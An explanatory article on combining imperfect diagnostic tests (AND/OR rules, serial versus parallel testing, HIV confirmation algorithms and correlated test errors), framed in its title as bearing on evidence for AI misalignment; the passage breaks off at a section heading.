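# Serial and parallel medical testing, correlated test errors, and requiring evidence of AI misalignment to agree

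## Sensitivity, specificity and the two rules for combining tests

Doctors seldom diagnose a serious illness from one test. A blood test may lead to a scan and the scan to a biopsy, and any of these can give the wrong answer. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 22 diagnostic pathways in health technology assessments published between 2009 and 2015, of which 16 contained more than one test. When two imperfect tests agree, a doctor has to decide how much more to believe them than either one alone. Researchers now ask the same question about tests for misalignment in artificial intelligence, in which an AI model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

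Part of the answer is arithmetic, and the arithmetic starts with a single test.

### What one test result is worth

Suppose that 10,000 people take test A and that 1,000 of them have the condition.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A positive | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Test A negative | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The columns give the test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative, here 8,550 of 9,000, or 95%. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, or 5%.

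A patient who has a test result wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which can be calculated from the rows of the table. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct, which here is 900 of 1,350, or 67%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are correct, which is 8,550 of 8,650, or 98.8%.

Likelihood ratios connect the two readings. The ratio for a positive result is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, 0.90/0.05 = 18, so a positive result is 18 times as common among people with the condition as among people without it. For a negative result, the ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. Multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it. Here the odds start at 1 to 9, so a positive result raises them to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is the same 67% probability found above.

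The PPV depends heavily on the starting odds. If only 100 of the 10,000 people have the condition, test A finds 90 of them and raises 495 false alarms, so its PPV drops to 15%. If only 10 have it, the test finds 9 of them and raises about 500 false alarms, so its PPV is below 2%. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in all three populations, but the PPV falls as the healthy people who produce the false alarms increasingly outnumber the people with the condition.

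### The order of testing and the rule for combining results

A doctor who adds a second test, B, must decide whether to run the tests in series or in parallel and how to combine their results. In serial testing, only some people take the second test, depending on their first result. In parallel testing, everyone takes both. Under the AND rule, which medical writers also call "believe the negative", a case counts as positive only if both tests are positive. Under the OR rule, or "believe the positive", one positive is enough.

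Tests run in series or in parallel can be combined with either the AND rule or the OR rule. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) lists COVID-19 antibody surveys that used different combinations. A nationwide survey in Slovenia ran two tests on everyone and applied the AND rule. A survey in Norrbotten County, Sweden, applied the same rule to tests in series, while researchers in three South African communities tested in parallel and used the OR rule.

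Teaching material often merges the order of testing with the rule for combining results. In Mississippi State University Extension's *Principles of Diagnostic Testing Series*, a guide for livestock owners and vets, "serial" means AND and "parallel" means OR. In Ohio State University's *Diagnostic Testing in Parallel*, parallel testing means that any positive result counts, yet the second test usually goes only to animals that were negative on the first, which is a serial order. Research papers do this too. *Evaluation of the performance of rapid diagnostic tests in point-of-care conditions*, a study of tests for Chagas disease in pregnant women in Colombia, reports sensitivities of 92.4% to 98.7% for "parallel" combinations and 86.1% to 96.2% for "serial" ones. The researchers calculated both sets from the same individual results, so the difference comes entirely from the rule and not from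 the order of testing.

This distinction is old in decision analysis. *Clinical Guidelines for Using Two Dichotomous Tests* (Hershey, Cebul and Williams, 1986) compared ten strategies that differed in which tests the doctor used, whether the doctor gave them together or in sequence, and what the doctor did when the results disagreed. Radiopaedia, an online reference for radiologists, also gives separate formulas for all four combinations of order (serial or parallel) and rule (AND or OR). The formulas for serial AND and parallel AND are algebraically identical, as are the two for OR, so accuracy depends only on the rule.

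### Accuracy under the AND rule and the OR rule

The standard formulas assume that the two tests err independently among people with the same true status. Among people who have the condition, a miss by test A does not change the probability of a miss by test B, and likewise for false positives among people who do not have it. Within each group, the probability of any pair of results is therefore the product of the two tests' separate probabilities. Across the whole population, the two tests' results are still correlated because both tests respond to the condition. Below, Se denotes sensitivity and Sp denotes specificity.

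Under the AND rule, a person with the condition counts as positive only if both tests detect it, and a person without it counts as positive only if both tests err:

- sensitivity = Se_A × Se_B
- specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp_A) × (1 − Sp_B)

The OR rule is the mirror image. The pair misses a case only if both tests miss it, and clears a healthy person only if both tests do:

- sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se_A) × (1 − Se_B)
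- specificity = Sp_A × Sp_B

Suppose test B is somewhat worse than test A, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The AND rule then has a sensitivity of 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% and a specificity of 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5%. The OR rule has a sensitivity of 1 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 98% and a specificity of 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. In the population of 10,000 with 1,000 cases, the four possible pairs of results are distributed as follows.

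| Result | Have the condition | Do not have it | Share who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 720 | 45 | 94% |
| Only A positive | 180 | 405 | 31% |
| Only B positive | 80 | 855 | 9% |
| Both negative | 20 | 7,695 | 0.3% |

Test A alone produces 450 false alarms and 100 missed cases. The AND rule cuts false alarms to 45 but raises missed cases to 280, while the OR rule cuts missed cases to 20 but raises false alarms to 1,305.

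The top row gives a first estimate of how much a second, agreeing test adds. After a positive on test A alone, the patient has a 67% chance of having the condition. A positive on test B as well raises this to 94%. Test B has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.10 = 8, so its positive result raises the odds from 2 to 1 to 16 to 1.

That factor of 8 holds in full only if the errors are independent. Böttcher and colleagues assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically do not report how their tests' results depend on one another, but they warn that real results may be correlated. Jain, Jónasson and colleagues (2021), in *A new combination testing methodology*, studied two COVID-19 antibody tests with measured sensitivities of 82.7% and 88.0% and specificities of 98.5% and 99.2%. From those figures, the OR formulas predict a sensitivity of 97.9% and a specificity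 of 97.7% for the pair, close to the observed 98.4% and 98.0%. For AND, the predicted sensitivity of 72.8% is also close to the observed 72.3%. But multiplying the false positive rates of 1.5% and 0.8% predicts about 1 false alarm in 8,000 healthy people, whereas the observed specificity of 99.6% implies 4 in 1,000, about thirty times as many. The study had only 500 negative samples, so one or two people account for the entire gap, and its size is unreliable. Still, the main advantage of the AND rule is its very small joint false positive rate, and an estimate of such a small rate can easily be wrong by a large factor.

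### What serial testing saves, and what it cannot repair

Since order does not affect accuracy, the advantage of serial testing is that it requires fewer tests. Under a serial AND rule, a negative result on test A is final, and only people who test positive take test B. HIV programmes also confirm diagnoses this way. In the example, 1,350 people take test B instead of 10,000, or 585 if the condition affects 1% of people. A serial OR rule avoids far fewer tests, because the 8,650 people who test negative on test A must take test B. Böttcher and colleagues calculate that, for typical tests, the AND rule avoids more tests than the OR rule until roughly half the population has the condition.

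*The Superiority of Sequential Over Simultaneous Testing* (Doubilet and Cain, 1985) proves a more general result about simultaneous strategies that use at least as many tests as there are treatment options. Under two common conditions, a doctor can replace such a strategy with a sequential one that has the same outcome and needs fewer tests on average. Sequential testing takes longer, however, so running both tests at once may be worth the extra expense when a laboratory needs days for each result.

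The order of the tests also affects cost. Starting with test B would send 1,700 people to a second test, compared with 1,350 if test A came first, and the final classifications would be the same. Under the AND rule, it is better to start with a test that is cheap, harmless and rarely positive.

In serial confirmation, only people who test positive on the first test take the second, so the sensitivity of the sequence cannot exceed that of its first test. Say test A is negative for 100 people who have the condition. None of them takes test B, although it would have been positive for 80 of them. Fanshawe and colleagues note that a second test, however good, cannot detect cases that an insensitive first test missed. To miss few cases, a programme therefore has to start with a sensitive test.

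Parallel testing with the AND rule misses the same 80 people, because the rule counts anyone with a negative result on either test as negative. But a clinic that has run both tests on everyone can see that these 80 had discordant results, as did the 180 cases that only test A detected, and a doctor can repeat a test or order a third. A clinic that tested serially also sees the discordant results for the 180, but it has only a negative result for the 80 because they never took test B.

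### Choosing a rule by its costs

Compared with the OR rule, the AND rule avoids 1,260 false alarms and misses 260 more cases. Whether that is a fair price depends on what each mistake costs. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a patient has the condition with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper course once p exceeds

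C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Equal costs put this threshold at 50%. The worse a missed case is by comparison, the lower the threshold falls.

In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) work through an ovarian cancer example. They put the risk of death or severe harm at 95% for a woman whose cancer doctors miss, 15% for one whose cancer they find and treat, and 5% for a healthy woman who has needless surgery. Correct treatment also carries risk, so the benefit of finding a cancer, 95 − 15 = 80, replaces C_FN. The threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. For the same prediction model, the threshold that produced the fewest errors was 31%. That threshold would be right only if a missed cancer were no worse than an unnecessary operation.

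The threshold also determines the best rule for combining tests. A doctor should act on every pair of results for which the chance of disease, listed in the last column of the second table, is above the threshold. Jain and colleagues classify antibody results in essentially this way. If a missed case is 16 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the ovarian example, the threshold is 6%. A positive on test B alone gives a 9% chance of disease, so the OR rule is best. If a missed case is 5 times as bad, the threshold is 17%, a positive on B alone is no longer enough, and the doctor should follow test A and ignore test B. If the two errors are equally bad, only a positive on both tests exceeds the threshold, so the AND rule is best. There are 16 possible ways to turn two results into one, but Böttcher and colleagues note that for two informative tests with independent errors, only AND, OR and one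 of the single tests are efficient, meaning that no alternative improves sensitivity or specificity without worsening the other.

Prevalence can change which rule is better, even if a missed case remains 16 times as harmful as a false alarm. Suppose the condition affects 1% of people instead of 10%. The chance of disease is then 59% after a double positive, 4% after a positive on A alone, and less than 1% after a positive on B alone. Only the double positive exceeds the 6% threshold, so the best rule changes from OR to AND. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed case as 16, the total harm in the population with 1,000 cases is 1,625 units under OR and 4,525 under AND. With 100 cases, it is about 1,470 under OR and about 500 under AND. A rarer disease can require more evidence because when nearly everyone is healthy, nearly all of a lenient rule's mistakes are false alarms.

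The same pattern appears with real tests for prostate cancer. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder combine two blood markers, the ratio of free to total prostate-specific antigen (sensitivity 91%, specificity 40%) and human kallikrein 2 (sensitivity 51%, specificity 78%). If the tests are independent, the AND rule has a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 87%, and the OR rule has 96% and 31%. Their model includes the cost of testing and assumes that treatment is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above 26%. In their model, the AND rule is best for men whose chance of cancer before testing is between 12% and 27%, the antigen test alone is best from 27% to 44%, and the OR rule is best from 44% to 63%. Below 12%, neither testing nor treatment is worthwhile, and above 63% it is best to treat without testing.

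These calculations assume that each test gives a yes or no result at a fixed cut-off. Many tests, including both prostate markers, yield a number, and a doctor could move the cut-off as the prior chance of disease changes. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that models that ignore this adjustment recommend too little testing.

England's COVID-19 programme changed its rule as prevalence changed. At first, people who tested positive on a rapid lateral flow test had to take a laboratory PCR test to confirm the result, which is a serial AND rule. Officials suspended the second test in January 2021 and restored it in March, when cases had fallen, because a positive result is more likely to be false at low prevalence, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *COVID-19 reintroducing confirmatory PCR testing* (2021). The agency suspended confirmation again in January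 2022, when infections were very high. Its *5 things you need to know about recent changes to testing* (2022) estimated the specificity of the rapid tests at 99.97% or more, which means at most 3 false positives per 10,000 uninfected people tested.

Suppose a rapid test detects 70% of infections. When 1 person in 20 is infected, 10,000 tests produce 350 true positives and about 3 false positives. Giving everyone who tests positive a second test would spare fewer than 1 in 100 of them a needless isolation. When 1 person in 1,000 is infected, the same number of tests produces 7 true positives and about 3 false positives, so a second test would spare about 3 in 10.

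## How HIV testing programmes screen and confirm

HIV programmes have confirmed positive results with further tests since the 1980s, and researchers have checked the outcomes in very large populations. A false positive can put a healthy person on lifelong treatment, and a false negative leaves someone with HIV untreated and able to infect others. Programmes therefore begin with a very sensitive test, then use more specific tests to rule out false positives.

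### The enzyme immunoassay and the Western blot

Until 2014, the standard US sequence tested for antibodies, the proteins that the immune system makes against HIV. It began with an enzyme immunoassay, which gives a single signal when antibodies in the blood bind to HIV proteins. If the result was positive, the laboratory ran a Western blot, which spreads the viral proteins along a strip so antibodies to each protein show up as a separate band. A diagnosis required a positive result on both tests, which is a serial AND rule.

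In *Measurement of the False Positive Rate in a Screening Program*, Burke, Brundage and colleagues (1988) measured how often such a sequence misdiagnosed applicants to the US military. They studied 17- and 18-year-olds from rural counties in states with few reported AIDS cases, because these applicants were very unlikely to have HIV. The programme tested 135,187 of them between October 1985 and June 1987, and 15 were positive. The researchers retested the 15 stored specimens with two Western blot methods, a radioimmunoprecipitation assay, and an immunoassay built from a cloned piece of the viral envelope. Fourteen were positive on every test and one was negative, so the programme had made one false positive diagnosis in 135,187 people.

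A news brief in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported this as an accuracy of 99.9993% and credited it to the screening test, but that figure is the specificity of the whole programme. The PPV was 14 out of 15, or 93%, because only about 1 applicant in 10,000 had HIV. The false positive rate is also imprecise because it rests on one event. The data are compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 24,000 or as low as 1 in several million.

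Burke and colleagues credited the low rate to four safeguards: a redundant, multistep sequence of tests, conservative criteria for reading Western blots, tight laboratory quality control, and a second, newly drawn blood specimen before establishing a diagnosis. If a clinic has swapped two patients' tubes, extra tests on the first specimen will not catch the mistake, because they will all agree on the wrong patient's result. The second specimen guards against this.

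All the retests in the military study were for antibodies, like the original tests. If an uninfected person has antibodies that happen to bind to HIV proteins, every one of these tests might be positive. Kleinman, Busch and colleagues (1998), in *False-Positive HIV-1 Test Results in a Low-Risk Screening Setting*, used a different check, a test for the virus's genetic material, RNA. They reviewed 5.02 million blood donations at five US blood centres from 1991 to 1995. The immunoassay was repeatedly positive for 4,650 donations, and 421 of these were also positive on the Western blot.

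The researchers flagged 39 of the 421 donors as possible false positives because their blots had no band for a viral protein called p31. Antibodies to p31 usually appear late in a new infection, so a missing band can mean an early infection or a false positive. RNA tests and later blood samples showed that 19 of the 39 donors had HIV and 20 did not. Those 20 amount to 1 false diagnosis per 251,000 donations (95% confidence interval, 1 in 173,000 to 1 in 379,000). At that rate, the two tests together would have misclassified about 50 US donors a year.

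If the donors with negative or indeterminate blots were uninfected, about 4,250 of the 4,650 positive immunoassays were false positives, and the Western blot removed all but 20 of them, raising the PPV from about 9% to 95%. These figures do not show whether the two tests erred independently, because the centres ran blots only on donations that had already tested positive. To check, they would also have had to run blots on donations that the immunoassay had cleared and compare the blot's error rates in the two groups.

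The 20 false diagnoses depended on how laboratories read the blot. For blood donors, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) originally required three bands: p24 from the core of the virus, p31, and a protein from its envelope, either gp41 or gp120/160. In 1993 it dropped p31 and accepted any two of p24, gp41 and gp120/160, because the stricter standard left too many people with early infections or late-stage AIDS without a clear result. Kleinman and colleagues applied the 1993 standard to all five years. By their count, it made 39 results without p31 positive, of which 19 were correct and 20 were wrong. A laboratory therefore has to choose between a strict and a lenient rule when it reads a single test, as well as when it combines several.

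Extra bands did not always add much evidence, because a single cross-reaction with part of gp41 can produce several envelope bands, and a second stray reaction to p24 or another protein can accompany it. All 5 of the suspect donors with envelope bands alone were uninfected, as were 13 of the 15 with envelope bands plus one other band. With two other bands, 2 of 7 were uninfected, and with three or more, none of 12 were. Two of the false positives were people who had received an experimental HIV vaccine, so their antibodies to the envelope proteins were probably real though they were uninfected.

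False diagnoses were about three and a half times as common among first-time donors (1 in 105,000) as among repeat donors. A likely reason is that false reactions persist in the same person, so earlier screening had already removed many people prone to them from the repeat donor pool. Later blood samples also suggest that the reactions persist. Of 15 uninfected donors who gave another sample more than five weeks later, only 5 tested negative on the immunoassay. The others still had antibody reactions, although most had lost at least one band. Testing a fresh sample catches swapped tubes and contamination, but it may reproduce a false reaction caused by the patient's own blood.

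The RNA test also gave initial false positives for 2 of the 38 donors the researchers tested. They attributed one to contamination of the stored sample and the other to positive samples in the same laboratory run. Neither error had anything to do with the donors' antibodies, so later antibody tests helped to reveal them. Kleinman and colleagues advised that when a blot lacked p31, laboratories should follow up with an RNA test, if feasible, and a second blood sample.

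### The current US sequence

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL) introduced a new sequence in 2014. According to the University of Washington's *HIV Testing and the Care Continuum*, it was meant to improve the diagnosis of early infections and of HIV-2, a less common type of the virus, and to deliver faster results with fewer indeterminate ones. APHL's *Suggested Reporting Language for the HIV Laboratory Diagnostic Testing Algorithm* (2025) keeps the same order of tests:

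1. An antigen/antibody test looks for antibodies to both types of HIV and for p24 itself, a viral protein that appears in the blood before antibodies do. A negative result normally ends the sequence.
2. If the first test is positive, an antibody differentiation test looks for antibodies again and distinguishes HIV-1 from HIV-2. A positive result establishes the diagnosis.
3. If the differentiation test is negative or indeterminate, an RNA test looks for the virus's genetic material.

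The possible results are as follows.

| Antigen/antibody test | Differentiation test | RNA test | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Not needed | Not needed | No HIV detected |
| Positive | Positive | Not needed | HIV |
| Positive | Negative or indeterminate | Positive | Acute (very early) HIV |
| Positive | Negative or indeterminate | Negative | First result was a false positive |

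The rule is "first AND (second OR third)", so the first test must be positive and either of the others can confirm it. The older sequence was "first AND second", with a Western blot as the second test.

The difference matters most in the first weeks of infection, when there is virus in the blood but few or no antibodies. Suppose 100 infected people take the tests at this stage. The antigen/antibody test detects 80 of them, the differentiation test detects only 10 of those 80, and the RNA test detects nearly all 100. Requiring positive results on both the antigen/antibody test and the differentiation test finds 10 infections. Allowing either the differentiation test or the RNA test to confirm a positive antigen/antibody test finds about 80. The Western blot used in the old sequence also needs antibodies, so many of these people would have received a negative or indeterminate result.

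A discordant result therefore has two main explanations, which Bailey and Anderson describe in *Risks of requiring a dedicated molecular specimen for HIV diagnosis* as a false positive on the screening test or an acute infection. The RNA test distinguishes between them. Their laboratory began requiring a separate blood specimen for the RNA test because of concern about contamination, which had also affected Kleinman's samples. A separate specimen reduces that risk, but a patient who does not return for another blood draw may go undiagnosed.

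Allowing two routes to confirmation greatly improves early detection but slightly raises the false positive rate. If the second test is wrongly positive for 1% of the people whom the first test falsely flags, and the RNA test is wrongly positive for 0.5% of the rest, the sequence confirms about 1.5% of the first test's false alarms instead of 1%.

Another weakness is that the sequence ends after a positive differentiation test, so the RNA test cannot correct an error that the first two tests share. A vaccine recipient with antibodies to HIV could test positive on both and be diagnosed without an RNA test for the virus itself. APHL notes that CDC guidance allows laboratories to use the RNA test second in some circumstances, including when a patient has taken part in a vaccine trial, or has symptoms and a known or suspected recent exposure.

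Indeterminate results can also require more than three steps. If one of the approved differentiation tests gives an indeterminate result for HIV-2, APHL advises laboratories to repeat it with a new cartridge. If the result is still indeterminate and a further test does not detect HIV-1 RNA, the laboratory should arrange a test specific to HIV-2 or recommend that the patient repeat the whole sequence in two to four weeks.

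The sequence cannot find an infection that its first test misses, such as the other 20 in the example. *HIV Testing* (Tsoi, Styer and colleagues, 2018), New York State's guideline for clinicians, addressed this problem in its August 2026 update. It now recommends ordering the antigen/antibody test and the RNA test at the same time when clinicians suspect acute infection. The detection window, the period after exposure in which a test becomes reliably positive, is 10 to 33 days for an RNA test, 18 to 45 days for a laboratory antigen/antibody test, and 23 to 90 days for an antibody-only test. For about the first 11 days, on average, no test can find the virus.

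Ordering both tests together changes the diagnostic rule, because the RNA test can now establish a presumptive diagnosis even if the antigen/antibody test is negative. This is close to an OR rule, which suits a patient with symptoms and a recent exposure, whose chance of infection is much higher than average. New York's guideline limits the resulting risk of false positives by setting a threshold. Clinicians may presume acute HIV and start treatment if the RNA test finds at least 200 copies per millilitre. If the count is lower and the antibody tests show no sign of HIV, they should repeat the RNA test and the antigen/antibody test within one to two weeks.

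People who take drugs to prevent HIV are harder to diagnose by any of these rules. The drugs can keep virus levels low and delay the antibody response, so the RNA test and the antibody tests may all miss the same infection. Tsoi and colleagues cite detection delays of 4 to 26 weeks with injectable cabotegravir, compared with 1 to 12 weeks with a common pill. For these patients, a positive first test followed by two negatives is not reliable evidence of a false positive, and clinicians may need to restart testing with a new blood sample.

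### WHO's move from two tests to three

Most HIV tests in low- and middle-income countries are rapid tests that a health worker can perform without a laboratory. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes strategies for combining them. Under its older rule, which *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes* traces to 1997, countries where at least 5% of adults had HIV could diagnose it after two consecutive positive tests, and other countries needed three. The aim was a PPV of at least 99%, meaning that at most one in every hundred diagnoses would be false.

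The 5% threshold referred to HIV prevalence among all adults, but the PPV depends on prevalence among the people who come for testing. These figures diverged as treatment expanded, because people who know they have HIV and are being treated still count towards national prevalence but do not need another diagnosis. In 2019, WHO therefore recommended three consecutive positive tests in every country, whatever its prevalence. By the end of 2022, an estimated 86% of people with HIV knew their status, and in most national programmes fewer than 5% of tests found HIV.

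WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2024), a guide for national programmes, confirms that the recommendation still stands, and WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024) retain the three-test strategy.

*Evidence and rationale for using WHO HIV testing strategies and algorithm* (2023), a presentation from the African Society for Laboratory Medicine (ASLM), includes a simplified calculation of how false positives fall with each test. In it, every test has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 98%, and 1% of the 100,000 people who come for testing have HIV. The first test is positive for 990 people with HIV and 1,980 without it, so its PPV is 33%. The second test leaves 980 true positives and 40 false ones, a PPV of 96%. The third leaves 970 true positives and fewer than one false positive.

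WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023), the information note on which the 2024 guide is based, has a fuller table that also allows for repeat tests after discordant results. It draws on modelling by Eaton, Sands and colleagues, in *Accuracy and performance of the WHO 2015 and WHO 2019 HIV testing strategies* (2021) and in an earlier annex to WHO's guidelines. At 1% positivity, the results per 100,000 people are as follows.

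| | Two positive tests required | Three positive tests required |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 47.4 | 0.95 |
| False negatives | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Inconclusive results | 40.7 | 87.4 |
| PPV | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| First tests used | 101,950 | 101,950 |
| Second tests used | 4,920 | 4,920 |
| Third tests used | 382 | 1,035 |
| Total cost | $365,198 | $366,830 |

Requiring a third positive cuts false positives by 98%, but about 10 fewer people with HIV receive a positive diagnosis at their first visit. Of those 10, 2 become false negatives. The others join the inconclusive group, whom the programme asks to come back, so most of the loss in sensitivity is a delay in diagnosis, which is harmless only if they return.

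The benefit of a third test depends on how many of the people tested have HIV. At 5% positivity, two tests have a PPV of 99.1%, which just meets WHO's standard. At 0.5%, their PPV is 91.2%, so about 1 diagnosis in 11 is wrong. A third test raises the PPV to 99.8%.

The third test adds little to the cost because so few people take it. In the table, the stricter rule adds 653 tests to about 107,000 and raises the bill by $1,632, or less than 0.5%. That is about $35 for each false diagnosis avoided. *The Cost of Not Retesting* (Eaton, Johnson and Gregson, 2017) puts the lifetime cost of treating one misdiagnosed person at $6,300. At 10% positivity, more people reach the third test, and avoiding a false diagnosis costs about $570, still much less than treatment.

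The order of the tests matters, as in any serial confirmation. WHO's *HIV testing services for people with presumptive and diagnosed TB* advises programmes to use the most sensitive test first, followed by two tests that are more specific. WHO also asks countries to study how often the candidate tests give false reactive results on the same specimens before choosing a combination.

### What to do when results disagree

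Many countries have used a third test as a tiebreaker when the first test is positive and the second is negative. The health worker accepts the third result, so a person whose third test is positive receives an HIV diagnosis despite the negative second test.

The figures above show why this majority vote works badly. Among 100,000 people with 1% positivity, about 1,940 people without HIV and 10 people with it are positive on the first test and negative on the second. A third test with a specificity of 98% is wrongly positive for 39 of the 1,940 and correctly positive for nearly all of the 10, so about four out of five diagnoses that depend on the tiebreaker are wrong. Even if all three tests err independently, the tiebreaker doubles the number of false positives that two tests alone would produce.

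Evidence from real programmes also links tiebreakers to false positive diagnoses. In a systematic review that WHO cites, 16 of the 30 studies that reported false positive diagnoses also reported the use of a tiebreaker. That share proves little unless we know how common tiebreakers were among programmes with few errors. Direct evidence comes from one of the 16 studies, in which researchers traced 123 of 129 false positives (95%) to the tiebreaker. WHO recommends against using tiebreakers.

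The tiebreaker has the same logical form as the US sequence, first AND (second OR third), but uses a different third test. A rapid-test tiebreaker usually detects antibodies again, so it can repeat the first test's mistake. The US sequence uses an RNA test, which does not respond to antibodies and can detect an infection too recent for the second test to find. A negative second test and a positive RNA test are therefore the pattern expected in early infection, whereas two positives and a negative from three antibody tests are simply a disagreement.

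WHO instead treats a persistent disagreement as inconclusive. If the first test is positive and the second is negative, the health worker repeats the first. If the repeat is also positive, the person should return after 14 days for the whole sequence again. Someone who is positive on the first two tests and negative on the third should also return after 14 days. WHO attributes inconclusive results to cross-reactions, mistakes by the health worker, faults in the kit, and infections so recent that the person is still developing antibodies. The two-week wait gives those antibodies time to appear.

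The model behind the outcomes table simplifies this procedure. Under the three-test strategy, it counts people as negative if their first two tests repeatedly disagree, whereas WHO's flowchart classifies them as inconclusive. In the two-test column, 382 people took a third test because of such a disagreement. A programme that followed the flowchart might therefore ask several hundred people per 100,000 to return, compared with 87 in the table.

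In addition to the three-test strategy, WHO recommends retesting everyone who has a positive diagnosis before they start treatment. A different health worker must carry out the retest, ideally at a different site. This guards against mislabelled specimens, misread or misrecorded results, and bad batches of kits, which a third test in the same room may not catch. A misdiagnosis is difficult to resolve once treatment has begun, because doctors may have to interrupt treatment to establish whether the person ever had HIV.

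Eaton and colleagues cite data on such errors from Malawi and Zimbabwe. In Malawi, 4.6% of people referred for treatment in 2015 were HIV-negative when retested. In Zimbabwe, laboratory tests in 2012 were negative for 77 of 2,033 women whom antenatal services had recorded as HIV-positive. Yet in a 2015 review, only 2 of 48 national policies called for retesting before treatment. In Eaton and colleagues' model of a population with 1% prevalence, retesting everyone with a positive diagnosis costs about $2,000 per 10,000 people originally tested. It cuts the number of uninfected people who start treatment from 9.2 to 0.03 and pays for itself within six months.

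Retesting helps this much in the model partly because of the assumption that a new health worker on a new occasion is unlikely to repeat the original mistake. After a false diagnosis, the model adds only a 5% chance that the same cause will make the retest wrong too. A higher chance would reduce the benefit, but the savings are so large that retesting would remain worthwhile under much less favourable assumptions.

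### What the figures for the third test assume

In WHO's table, the third test reduces false positives from 47.4 to 0.95. This matches a false-positive rate of 2% on the third test, regardless of the first two results (47.4 × 0.02 = 0.95). The calculation therefore treats the 47 people who have already had two false positives as no more likely than other uninfected people to get a false positive on the third test.

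The 47.4 comes from the same reasoning, plus the effect of repeat testing. Two independent tests would both be wrong for 99,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 39.6 people. Another 1,940 uninfected people have a positive first test and a negative second one, and in the model they take both tests again. The published figure fits if, on repeat testing, the first test has a 20% chance of being wrong again and the second has a 2% chance of being wrong. That adds 1,940 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 7.8 people, for a total of 47.4. The same assumptions reproduce the table's false positives at the other levels of positivity, as well as its 382 third tests and 87.4 inconclusive results. The model therefore appears to include correlated errors between repeats of the same test, but not between different tests.

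The 2017 model by Eaton and colleagues used the same specificity of 98% for each test, but the researchers added a 20% chance that a false positive on one test would carry over to the next, to account for human error and environmental conditions that could spoil both tests. With 1% prevalence and three positive tests required, this model produces 92 false positives per 100,000 people. That is nearly a hundred times the 0.95 in WHO's table, and it lowers the PPV from 99.9% to 91.3%, far below the 99% standard. The third test still removes about four in five of the remaining false positives, compared with the 49 in 50 expected without carry-over.

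Eaton and colleagues assumed the 20% rather than measuring it. They chose their assumptions to match the performance of real programmes, where studies had put the specificity of the whole testing sequence at between 98.5% and 99.5%. Their model's specificity was higher than those estimates, at 99.6% for two tests and 99.9% for three. Poor individual tests or careless work could also explain the field results, but a programme in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, did find uninfected people who tested positive on two different tests.

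In a study of household survey data from Nigeria, which WHO cites as confirming its modelling, HIV prevalence was 1.4% and two positive tests had a PPV of 94%. At that prevalence, the assumptions behind WHO's table predict a PPV of about 97%, and those of the 2017 model predict about 76%. The Nigerian result looks much closer to what independent errors would produce, but only if each test had a specificity of 98%, and many rapid tests have a higher specificity. If each test in Nigeria had a specificity of 99%, independent errors would have produced a PPV above 99%, and the observed number of false positives would be eight or nine times the prediction.

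## How correlated errors change the accuracy of a pair of tests

The 20% carry-over in Eaton and colleagues' HIV model is a form of conditional dependence, which means that two tests' results are linked even among people with the same true status. For any pair of tests, two numbers are enough to describe the effect of this dependence: one for people with the condition and one for people without it.

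### Agreement that the condition does not explain

Two good tests often agree even when their errors are unrelated, because both respond to the condition. Suppose two tests each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, their errors are independent, and half the people tested have the condition. The tests agree on 86% of people, whereas two unrelated sets of results with the same share of positives would agree on 50%. Kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, is 0.72. Kappa also changes with prevalence. If only 1% of people have the condition, it is 0.13 for the same two tests, although their errors are still independent.

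To find shared errors, a researcher must separate people by true status and then compare the tests within each group. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* defines dependence within a group as positive if the tests agree more often than expected from their accuracy, and negative if they agree less often.

*Sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests interpreted in series or parallel*, a manual page for the statistics package epiR, gives a worked example with a PCR test and a fluorescent antibody test for infectious salmon anaemia, a viral disease of fish. The predicted rows below assume independent errors.

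| | Both positive | Only PCR positive | Only antibody test positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 176 infected fish, observed | 134 | 29 | 4 | 9 |
| 176 infected fish, predicted | 128 | 35 | 10 | 3 |
| 574 uninfected fish, observed | 0 | 12 | 28 | 534 |
| 574 uninfected fish, predicted | 1 | 11 | 27 | 535 |

The PCR test missed 13 infected fish and the antibody test missed 38. If those errors were independent, about 3 infected fish would have tested negative on both, but 9 did, so the errors were positively dependent among infected fish. The errors showed almost no dependence among uninfected fish, but 574 fish are too few to be sure, because less than one double false positive was expected.

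### One covariance for each group

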